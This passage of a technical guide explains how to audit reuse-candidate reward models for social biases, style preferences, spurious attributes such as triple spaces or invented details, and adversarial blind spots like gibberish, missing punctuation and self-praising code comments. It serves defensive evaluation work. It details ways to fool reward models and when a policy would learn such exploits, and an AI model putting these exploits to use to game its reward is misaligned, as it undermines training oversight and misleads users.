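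Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to prefer irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, which would be a serious fault in best-of-N sampling. When the prompt explicitly asked it to continue the text, the figure dropped to about 13%, and the model's overall preference for anti-stereotypes disappeared. An auditor who tested only the first wording would have missed that both results depend on the prompt.

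The results on safety and morality are more reassuring. The five models scored the safe response higher in 84% to 92% of pairs, and the action that followed a social norm higher in 88% to 95%, although the prompt never stated the norm. In the safety data, four of the five were least accurate on pairs about discrimination. Accuracy on ethical reasoning was lower, at 70% to 75%, but mismatched prompts like the one described above lowered the scores.

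Benchmark rank is a poor substitute for these tests. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, morality and ethics, but at −0.09 with the size of the gender preference on WinoGender. Without the DPO policies, the first correlation fell to 0.48 and was not statistically significant.

A borrower has to test the checkpoint itself for social preferences, because the evidence conflicts on how to predict them from a model card. Kumar and colleagues found that different base models ended up with similar prefix preferences after training on the same Reddit data, and attributed this to the data. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the family of the base model predicted the avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than benchmark rank did. INF-ORM, whose training data derives from Skywork's, did not share the Skywork model's clear preference for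 male pronouns. Preference data may overwrite the attitudes it addresses often and leave others unchanged.

### Preference for particular models' writing

Reward models can also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured this in the five reward models they had tested for length bias. They took 4,800 responses from 24 language models to realistic user prompts and calculated how probable each response was under ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

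For a model $m$, let $s_m$ be the log probability of a response divided by its length in bytes, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable. Plain, predictable text scores high under every model, so Fein and colleagues subtracted the median for the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of the other models' } s.$$

If a response scores −0.50 under a Qwen model and the median under the other models is −0.55, $\Delta s_m$ is 0.05, and the text is more typical of Qwen than of the other models. They then correlated $\Delta s_m$ with the reward.

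The average size of the correlation was small, from 0.08 for Ai2's model to 0.12 for the smallest Skywork model. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. Squaring these correlations shows roughly how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with style, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% for individual language models.

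These correlations may be partly legitimate, because some language models write better answers than others. They also pool responses to different prompts, which can mislead for the same reason as it does with length. An auditor can address both problems by having several models answer the same checkable questions, keeping correct answers of similar length, and correlating style with score within each question. The method needs access to a model's probabilities, so it can't measure a preference for the style of closed models such as GPT or Claude, even though their text is common in preference data.

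Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, suggest how such a preference arises. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people compared answers from 21 language models, and trained small reward models from Llama-3.2-1B on 25 subsets, with each preference pair in 20 of them. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability that reward models trained on it gave to the human choice, minus the average for those not trained on it. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5, which means that the models trained on the pair got it right mainly because they had seen it.

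One of the strongest predictors of the results was which language models had written the two answers. On unseen pairs, the reward models did badly when people had preferred an answer from a generally less popular model. They did much better on those pairs when the pairs were in the training data. They had apparently learned which models' answers people usually prefer and memorised the exceptions. The reward models broadly favoured the same language models as people did, so this shortcut works unless a weak model writes the better answer or a policy learns to imitate a popular style without the quality.

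A different shortcut appeared in a second dataset, in which a single model had written all the answers in each comparison. The reward models predicted unseen choices much less well for people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to how the dataset was collected. A team that checks only overall accuracy before reusing a reward model could therefore miss a group of users whose preferences it predicts badly. These findings are associations in small models, and the estimates are noisy because there were only five held-out runs per pair. A scaled-down repeat with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

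### Checks that fit into a day

Most of these tests need little computation. Malik and colleagues' eight-minute run of RewardBench 2 on an 8B model works out to roughly 15 responses a second. The estimates below assume that speed, though one-word answers should run faster.

| Check | What the reward model scores | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and communion words | 263 words on 54 prompts | 15 minutes |
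| Exhaustive token search | 128,000 tokens on one prompt | Up to 2.5 hours |
| StereoSet and WinoGender | About 7,100 sentences | 8 minutes |
| User's gender or race | 500 questions, two answers, two identities | 2 minutes |
| Style of ten language models | 4,800 responses | 5 minutes, plus a pass through each language model |

Preparing the tests takes longer than scoring, especially writing answer pairs for the identity test and downloading ten language models for the style test. A team with only one day should leave the style test until last. It should run every social test with at least two prompt wordings and score one set twice with different batch sizes, to learn how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

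Measuring memorisation as Verhoeven and colleagues did is impractical, because it takes 25 training runs on data that the borrower often doesn't have. But PRISM records which model wrote each answer, and the roughly 30,000 answers in its opening turns take about half an hour to score. The auditor can compare the reward model's accuracy on pairs where the generally preferred model won with its accuracy on pairs where that model lost. Accuracy should drop somewhat on the second group, because it includes more careless votes. A reward model whose accuracy drops much further than that of other candidates on the same pairs is probably relying on style.

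## Searching for biases that nobody thought to test

Most tests so far start from an attribute that the auditor already suspects, such as length or flattery. Wang and colleagues built a search in which a language model proposes the attributes. They found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B often scores an answer higher when its words are separated by three spaces instead of one. The search needs only the reward model's scores, whereas other methods use its weights or training data.

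### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. For each topic, one language model invented situations a user might be in, and another wrote prompts for those situations. They searched each topic separately for biases because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. For example, it may favor lists in how-to guides.

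The search of a topic goes as follows:

1. Six open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that distinguish them. The researchers reversed the scores first, so that the reward model's favourites looked like the worst answers and the language model searched them for faults. They didn't mention reward model biases, because the language model might then have listed the well-known ones. Merging similar proposals leaves up to 64 candidates.
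3. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to existing answers. This gives the attribute's bias strength $R(A)$, the average change in score. Up to 40% of the candidates drop out here, those with the lowest $R(A)$. The LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the remaining pairs to give its win rate $J(A)$, and up to 30% more drop out for having the highest $J(A)$.
4. The search keeps the 16 candidates with the best trade-off between a high $R(A)$ and a low $J(A)$.
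5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor. Survivors and variations return to step 3.

The search measures its candidates five times, on new samples of prompts, and keeps ten after the last round. It considers up to 320 attributes per topic: the initial 64 and 64 variations in each of four later rounds.

The search finds the best trade-offs by selecting candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. Suppose attribute A has an $R(A)$ of 2.0 and a $J(A)$ of 0.40, B has 1.0 and 0.10, and C has 0.5 and 0.30. A and B both qualify because each is better than the other on one measure, but B beats C on both, with a higher $R$ and a lower $J$. The search takes A and B, then repeats the comparison among the remaining candidates until it has enough. An attribute that the judge strongly dislikes can therefore survive for a while even if the reward model doesn't favour it.

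The ten finalists for each topic then went through a stricter test on held-out prompts, with rewriters from three companies. Typically no more than five per topic passed. The researchers removed duplicates and any biases that people wouldn't mind, then tested the rest on another set of unseen prompts.

### Ten confirmed biases

Seventeen candidates from seven of the 20 topics reached the final test, and ten passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows the range of results across the three rewriters.

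| Topic | Attribute | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08–0.18 |
| The model's consciousness | Explanations of terms in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26–0.39 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously from interactions | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Political opinions | Opening that promises objective analysis "as an AI" | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36–0.41 |
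| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for the user's vigilance | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09–0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17–0.26 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11–0.55 |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12–0.33 |
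| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that lead to getting caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21–0.57 |

Two of the ten are weaker than the count suggests. At least two rewriters had to agree, but this rule was applied separately to the reward model and the judge. For encouragement to gather evidence, only GPT-5 mini's rewrites showed the full pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites raised the score, but the judge slightly preferred them to the originals, and Grok 4.1 Fast's did not raise the score. The result for mistakes that lead to getting caught has the same problem. An auditor could avoid it by requiring both conditions to hold for the same rewriter.

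Some of the other results may have a simpler explanation. Many of the published examples start from a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with this", and add a sentence with the attribute. The reward model may favour any relevant sentence after such a refusal, whether it suggests a therapist or something else. Adding an unrelated, harmless sentence of the same length to the same refusals would show how much of the reward gain comes from the attribute.

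### From a typo to triple spaces

The search found triple spaces through two attributes that the reward model scored low. One sampled answer to the political prompts happened to contain a typo, and the language model proposed typos as an attribute.

| Stage | Attribute | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial proposal | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| First variation | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
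| Second variation | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| Third variation | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

A search that kept only attributes with a positive $R(A)$ would have stopped at typos. These figures come from small batches of prompts, so they differ from those in the final test.

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 pairs for each. The score clearly rose on 11 topics and fell on seven. The largest rise, 2.37 points, was on requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and the largest fall, 3.68 points, was on requests to draft a workplace email. The average change across the 20 topics was only about +0.07, so a test on a mixture of these prompts would probably have missed the bias. Conversational prompts mostly showed it, while code, mathematics and emails did not, perhaps because spacing matters more in those formats.

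### Invented facts about events that never happened

A search may report an attribute that is a narrow case of a broader bias. For one topic, questions about plausible but fictitious events such as a newspaper correction that was never printed, the search found that the reward model favoured unsourced quotations. One example added the sentence "Continental Times editor-in-chief Jane Doe said, 'That's false.'" to an answer that had declined to discuss the newspaper.

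This led Wang and colleagues to write a broader attribute by hand, the presence of specific, subtly false details about the event. They told the rewriters to keep the length and tone, and not to turn refusals into answers or answers into refusals. The false details raised the score by 2.52 points on average (margin of error 0.51), but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 points predicts that people would choose that version about 93% of the time.

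This is the most worrying result of the search, because a policy could easily learn to invent details. Wang and colleagues suggest that such rewards may help explain why RLHF sometimes makes language models more convincing without making them more accurate, but they didn't train a policy to test this. An auditor should read the pairs behind each finding to see whether a more general description fits them and, if one does, test it too.

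### Planted biases and what the search misses

To learn what the search overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted biases for three attributes that a simple program can detect: an affirmative opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used a single reward model to produce both the reward score and the judge's score. When an answer had the attribute, they added a fixed bonus to its reward score and subtracted the same amount from its judge's score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them. Then they checked whether the language model proposed the planted attribute.

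The search often found the bonus for answers that start with "Sure", even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The researchers read this as a sign that the language model can suggest features because they stand out in the answers, not only because they separate high scores from low ones. Starting with "Sure" is an obvious feature to suggest, so finding it is weak evidence that the search would find stranger biases.

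How often the attribute occurred in the sampled answers mattered much more. The language model was most likely to propose an attribute that some answers had and others lacked, and tended to miss one that was very rare or nearly universal. With only ten attempts per setting, the exact rates are uncertain. The test also covered only the initial proposals, and the later variations can find rare attributes. They found triple spaces, which none of the sampled answers contained, but only because of a chance typo. An auditor could rely less on luck by adding some odd answers to the initial sample, with broken formatting, false claims or changes of tone.

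Wang and colleagues argue that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. This claim is reasonable for the kinds of prompt they used, but finding no bias in 13 topics is only weak evidence that none exists there. They wrote the topics by hand and used language models to write the prompts, so both may differ from what real users ask. The search also covered only one family of reward models.

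It is also unclear how much the repeated rounds help. The researchers compared five-round, three-round and single-round searches, giving each the same 320 attributes. The five-round search did best overall and the single-round search did worst. However, they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any attributes that passed validation, so the ranking could change if the comparison were repeated.

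### Which findings a policy could learn

A policy may never learn to exploit a bias that the search finds, because training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes. An auditor should therefore consider how common an attribute already is in the policy's answers, as well as its bonus. With the settings from the earlier example of lists in how-to guides (scores divided by 10 and $\beta = 0.05$), the 1.2-point bonus for triple spaces multiplies their odds by $e^{0.12/0.05} \approx 11$. If one answer in a million has triple spaces before training, about 11 in a million will have them afterward.

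Explanations in brackets are a more practical concern. They appeared in 5.5% of the sampled answers to questions about the model's consciousness, and the middle estimate of their bonus is 1.54 points. The same formula raises their frequency to about 56%. A team that ranks findings this way should count how often each attribute appears in its own policy's answers, since the six models that Wang and colleagues sampled may write differently. A rare attribute can still matter if another part of training makes it common first.

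### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer*, which explains why one answer scored above another, can also suggest biases. He et al. first trained it to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. They then sampled several explanations for each pair of answers and tested each explanation by adding the behaviour it described to one answer and removing it from the other. They used explanations that passed both tests as chosen examples for DPO and the rest as rejected examples. The trained explainer produces an explanation in one pass, but testing it still requires rewriting the answers.

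To look for biases, He and colleagues applied it to 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older public reward model. After filtering and grouping the explanations, they identified six suspicious preferences:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or technical wording that makes an answer seem more expert
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning related topics that the user didn't ask about
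- firmer wording than the content justifies
- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer seem well calibrated

The last of these biases, a preference for unsupported confidence figures, is the least familiar. In one example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model. The rewritten answer gives the same 70% as the original but adds a confidence level of "roughly 80–90%", which nothing in the question supports. A test for hedging would probably miss this preference, because the added figure expresses doubt but also sounds authoritative.

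The explainer is less open-ended than it appears, because its training data included two collections of known reward-hacking patterns, one of them from the work of Bharadwaj and colleagues on flattery and verbosity. It had therefore been trained on examples of padding and jargon before it identified them as biases. Across three reward models, between 38% and 48% of its explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without any special training. The best explainer for each reward model beat GPT-4o by 6 to 13 points. For a single audit, it may be simpler to ask a strong general model for explanations and test more of them. Training an explainer makes more sense for a team that will examine the same reward model repeatedly.

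### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

An auditor with the weights can also examine the reward model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild these activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as an apology or a web address.

Reward models suit this method because a scalar reward model ends in a single list of weights, $w$, that converts its final activations $h$ into a score. If the autoencoder rebuilds $h$ from features with directions $d_i$ and strengths $f_i$, the score is approximately

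$$r \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}.$$

A feature with a strength of 3 and a $w \cdot d_i$ of 0.2 adds about 0.6 points to the reward. The auditor can rank the features by $w \cdot d_i$ and read the texts that activate the highest-ranked ones. The formula applies directly only to the final activations, since later layers transform any features the autoencoder finds earlier in the model.

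*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) applied this kind of analysis to a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find the features that most raised or lowered the score. Riggs and Brinkmann then used these features to write a high-scoring "jailbreak" answer by hand. A reader of the post objected that many of the features looked superficial, such as one that penalised web addresses, but a superficial feature with a large effect is useful to find in an audit. Auditors could also use the features to check counterfactual pairs, as the post's discussion suggests. For example, an edit meant only to shorten an answer might also remove its final punctuation, and the features would reveal this second change.

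*SAFER* (2025) narrows the search to safety. It compares feature activations on chosen and rejected answers from a safety dataset, has the features rated for relevance to safety, and keeps only those with the highest rating. This makes the results easier to read but requires choosing the subject in advance. Wang and colleagues tried to find undesirable features that raise the score. This was less successful than their search, but they still consider the approach viable.

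Nadaf (2026) gives a reason for caution in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. Nadaf compared two ways of judging how important each component of a model is. The first measures how much the component contributes directly to the final score. The second replaces the component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse answer and measures how much the score changes. The two methods barely agreed, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 across the components of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one pair of answers, a component in Skywork's last layer contributed 5.6 points directly, but replacing its activity had almost no effect, while replacing the activity of a component in the first layer moved the score by 30 points.

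The comparison used only three answer pairs per model, so the exact correlations are unreliable. But it shows that a part of the model can appear to determine the score when it doesn't, and the same could be true of an autoencoder's features. An auditor should therefore treat a feature with a high $w \cdot d_i$ as a possible bias and test it by editing text.

Directions for named concepts need the same check. Nadaf extracted directions for confidence and for hedging from pairs of answers and added each to the Skywork model's activations. Both raised the score by similar amounts, although the concepts are nearly opposite. The directions probably share something else, such as a general difference between good and bad answers. The library also includes tests for length, formatting and sycophancy, but each uses only one to three pairs, so an auditor would need to supply many more.

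### ArmoRM's 19 labelled scores

Some reward models seem interpretable because they score named qualities separately. ArmoRM, which supplied most of the labels for Skywork's 2024 data, produces 19 scores with names such as helpfulness, honesty and code style. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a small network weights each score according to the prompt, so that safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem. The final score is the weighted sum.

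Each score's label describes the data it learned to predict. The honesty score predicts GPT-4's honesty ratings in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. One of the two helpfulness scores predicts ratings by about 200 people in the United States, and the other predicts ratings by GPT-4. A high honesty score therefore means GPT-4 would probably have rated the answer as honest, not that the answer's facts were checked.

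The scores also overlap. ArmoRM's developers found that most of them correlated strongly with the verbosity score, so they subtracted a multiple of verbosity from each:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

The developers chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the correlation zero on UltraFeedback. The correction may not hold on other prompts, and because the correlation is pooled across prompts, a value of zero can hide a length preference among responses to the same prompt. All 19 scores are also computed from the same internal activations of FsfairX, an earlier reward model that the developers left unchanged, so ArmoRM and FsfairX are poor checks on each other.

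Before relying on a score's label, an auditor should test it on answers that people have rated separately for several qualities. HelpSteer2, for example, has human ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The auditor can select pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ by at least 2 points on one quality and at most 1 on the others. The matching score should rank these pairs correctly more often than the other 18 scores do. If the safety score predicts helpfulness as well as the helpfulness score does, both may be measuring general quality. Ordinary preference data is a poor test because people may choose answers for different reasons. A score that measures honesty perfectly would fail to predict a choice based on clarity.

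### When the preference data is public

If a reward model's makers released its preference data, an auditor can look for biases there without running the model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the text of the answers. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, the autoencoder breaks the list down into readable features, and a statistical selection step finds the features that predict which answer people chose. In an earlier version of the paper, a typical feature was "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", and five to ten such features accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. In the final version, which covers seven datasets, a few features again explain most of the signal.

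The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those the annotators expressed. If the two answers in every pair are equally formal, an auditor can't tell from the labels whether the annotators like formality. The reward model will still score formal and informal answers differently, and that preference may come from its base model. An auditor should directly test features that don't vary within pairs, as well as those the data clearly favours.

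*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) condenses preference data into a short list of written principles, which can also expose annotators' biases. Either method would suit Skywork's 2024 data, which is public and small, but not the data behind Skywork-Reward-V2, which remains private. A preference may be weaker in the reward model than in its training data, so the auditor still has to measure $R(A)$ on the model itself.

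### Access and cost

| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | Scores | Calls to the judge and rewriters |
| RewardExplainer | Scores | Rewrites, and two rounds of training for a model with 4 to 12 billion parameters |
| Sparse autoencoder on the reward model | Weights | 8 to 24 hours on one A100 processor per layer, then reading the features |
| Replacing components one by one | Weights | About 30 minutes per pair for an 8B model |
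| Testing labelled scores | The separate scores, usually from the weights | Finding answers with separate human ratings |
| Analysis of preference data | Data | Embedding the answers and reading the features |

The hardware figures are Nadaf's estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model. The judge was the largest expense in the automated search, and the final test of 17 attributes alone involved about 13,000 rewritten answers. A team can save money by searching only the topics its product will cover, and by using a cheaper judge in the early rounds and a stronger one for validation. Most teams reusing a reward model should start with this search, because it works without weights or data and directly produces a list of attributes with measured effects. An autoencoder is worth the extra work mainly when the search keeps finding odd preferences, such as triple spaces, that seem to share a cause.

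## Searching for inputs that receive high scores by mistake

A bias shows up as an average difference across ordinary answers. A reward model can also have blind spots, which are unusual inputs that it scores wrongly. For example, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward can give high scores to answers without any punctuation. Almost all ordinary answers have punctuation, so a benchmark is unlikely to reveal this flaw, but a policy may start to write such text during training. Some tests for blind spots take minutes, while others need as much compute as training a policy.

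### Bad answers that look good

The easiest test is to use a fixed set of bad answers that look good. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of a good and a bad answer in 13 subcategories. Of these, 419 pairs come from RewardBench, and the other 784 cover law, policy and compliance. For those 784, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5 mini then created each bad answer by adding one flaw to the good one while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. In one pair, a tenant asks how to fight an eviction from a home with mould and unreliable heating. The bad answer reads much like the good one but adds fabricated or unsupported legal citations.

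Liu and colleagues tested eight public reward models on 967 of the pairs. The table shows how often each model failed to score the good answer higher.

| Reward model | Fake authority | Broken reasoning | Over-agreement | Off-topic | Polish without substance | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 43% | 26% | 17% | 48% | 24% | 32% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 10% | 34% | 37% | 48% | 21% | 30% |
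| RM-Mistral-7B | 16% | 21% | 21% | 53% | 28% | 29% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 19% | 21% | 26% | 46% | 24% | 28% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 45% | 16% | 35% | 11% | 20% | 26% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 16% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 12% | 20% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 11% | 18% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 28% | 16% | 14% | 8% | 16% | 16% |

Error rates vary widely within these categories. In the broken reasoning category, six of the eight models never preferred an answer that put the burden of proof on the wrong party, but all eight had error rates of 21% to 54% on answers that left out part of a legal test. In the over-agreement category, GRM-Llama3.2-3B preferred answers that dropped necessary caveats in 79% of pairs, and FsfairX did so in 60%. This fits the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in other reward models.

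Made-up court cases fooled the smallest Skywork-V2 model in 66% of pairs and the 3B model in the same series in only 15%, although the two share a training pipeline. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another in its series.

Some of these errors may reflect style rather than blind spots, since only the bad answers went through GPT-5 mini at the end and its style may have raised their scores. One subcategory adds heavy legal jargon but keeps the legal conclusion, so preferring those answers is a matter of style. A model fitted to RewardBench would also look better on the off-topic and polish pairs. The legal subcategories have only about 70 test pairs each, so the margin of error is up to 12 points. The full set takes an 8B model about three minutes, so a team in another field could feasibly write and test a few hundred pairs of its own.

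### Rewordings that keep the meaning

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some of the changes resemble Reward Auditor's perturbations, but Wu and colleagues measured accuracy instead of confidence. They tested seven scalar and three generative reward models. The table shows accuracy before and after six of the changes for two scalar models and one generative model, Skywork-Critic.

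| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
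| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The mathematics result shows a flaw in the benchmark as well as in the models. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the final result is always boxed in the right answer and placed under a heading in the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats, Skywork's model lost 23 points and InternLM2 lost none, so Skywork's original score evidently depended in part on the format.

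The misleading comments are the most worrying change for training because a policy could easily learn to praise its own code, while it is much less likely to start using look-alike letters. Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" to each line of correct code and "good" to each line of faulty code, and accuracy across the ten models fell to between 10% and 63%. Adding "bad" to both versions changed accuracy by 7 points or less for eight of the models, so the drop came mostly from the praise or criticism in the comments.

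Paraphrases, like Reward Auditor's translations, can blur the difference between two answers. To make reward models less sensitive to paraphrasing, Wu and colleagues trained one to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Paraphrasing lowered this model's accuracy by 1.4 points on chat pairs and 3.9 on safety pairs, compared with 5.0 and 11.8 for a model without this training. Training could not have recovered so much if the paraphrases had erased the difference between the answers. On RewardBench's harder chat pairs, however, the training hardly changed the drop in accuracy, so blurring may explain more of the drop there.

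The most accurate of the seven scalar models on the original benchmark also lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes, so an auditor comparing several candidates should rank them again on the changed pairs. This takes up to three hours for an 8B model.

### Automated search for failures

Fixed tests check only for flaws that somebody has thought of. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find new flaws. The model earned rewards for answers that the target reward model scored above average and another reward model scored very low. The researchers checked whether people and LLM judges preferred an ordinary answer to the one the search found. The table gives the success rates for three large reward models. For comparison, it includes ordinary training against the same reward model, run for three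 times the optimal length.

| Target reward model | Flaw found | Success rate, people | Success rate, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary training, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish within a long text | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 82% | 18% |

The success rates are evidence that the search works, but they don't measure how often an ordinary policy would run into these flaws. Ordinary training did little better than replacing words with synonyms, which succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases. In a simulated version of the experiment, the overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. People should also check the findings. For the 70B model, Llama 405B identified the problem in only 24% of cases, perhaps because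 it misjudged the same answers.

The search relies on two reward models disagreeing, so it misses any flaw they share. Disagreement is informative only when it is large. In the simulation, where a strong reward model stood in for human judgement, disagreement barely correlated with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05) but correlated strongly with it on the answers from the search (−0.70). A team with two candidate reward models can therefore treat a very large gap between their normalised scores as a warning and ignore small ones.

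Each search took about 190 A100 GPU-hours, as much as training an 8B policy in the same project. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a search that needs no reinforcement learning. It starts with a language model that reliably writes bad answers and steers its choice of words towards a higher reward. The result should be a fluent bad answer with a score that is too high. The same method in reverse finds good answers that score too low.

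Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on reward models that they had trained on two sets of safety preferences, and they plot the success rates without giving numbers. Steering was clearly better than random edits or prompts based on known attributes at finding good answers that scored too low. It did about as well as these simpler methods at finding bad answers that scored too high, which matter more for reward hacking. Giving it a wider choice of words uncovered more of these failures but made the text less readable. An auditor might therefore try simple edits first. The method produces only examples, so someone still has to work out what they have in common.

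Failures seem to transfer poorly between reward models. Bukharin and colleagues found a different flaw in each of their three target models. Transfer was weak for the Skywork model and absent between the two Nemotron models, even though the same company made both. A published list of failures is therefore a poor substitute for searching the model a team plans to use. Poor transfer also makes a second reward model useful as a check, because it will often give low scores to inputs that the first one scores too highly.

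### Meaningless text with high scores

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for high-scoring text that no reader would mistake for an answer. They trained a language model to earn high scores, but scrambled its output before the reward model scored it. The resulting text mixed fragments of code, several languages and repeated symbols. They compared it with GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts, taking eight samples per prompt, and repeated the experiment with a second scrambling method.

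| Average score or success rate | Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish from the search, two versions | 33.6 and 43.8 | 16.9 and 14.8 |
| Share of it that outscored GPT-5 | 97.6% and 100% | 97.9% and 92.9% |

The Llama-based model has the highest average score on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, so a good benchmark score does not rule out this kind of failure. Random gibberish scored badly, so a quick test with nonsense text would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for each reward model and did not report whether the text that wrongly received a high score from one also did so from the other.

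The score of a partial text could also be misleading. In one version of the search against the Llama-based model, the first 1,792 tokens of the gibberish averaged about 7 points, well below the scores of GPT-5's answers. Including the last 256 tokens raised the average above 30. The search had optimised only complete texts, so the low partial scores don't show that shorter gibberish is harmless.

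### Whether a KL penalty keeps the policy away

Such results may seem irrelevant to training, because the KL penalty keeps a policy close to the text it wrote at the start. Pathmanathan and Huang make this argument themselves: if the starting policy doesn't produce an oddity, the reward model won't guide it there. The formula for the ideal policy shows when this is true. Because a score advantage of $s$ buys a factor of $e^{s/\beta}$, a kind of answer with a small starting probability $p$ becomes common only if

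$$\frac{s}{\beta} \gtrsim \log \frac{1}{p}.$$

The argument holds for the gibberish. The highest-scoring version beat GPT-5's answers by 26 points. If a team divides scores by 10 and sets $\beta$ to 0.05, the left side is about 53. Even if the starting policy had a 50% chance of writing each next token of the gibberish, which is a very generous assumption, the right side would be about 1,420 for a text of 2,048 tokens. Zhang and colleagues had switched off the KL penalty for their search.

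Other failures are much closer to normal text. Suppose one answer in 10,000 lacks punctuation, and leaving it out adds 5 points to the score. With the same settings, the left side is 10 and the right side is 9.2, so the ideal policy would leave out punctuation in about 69% of its answers.

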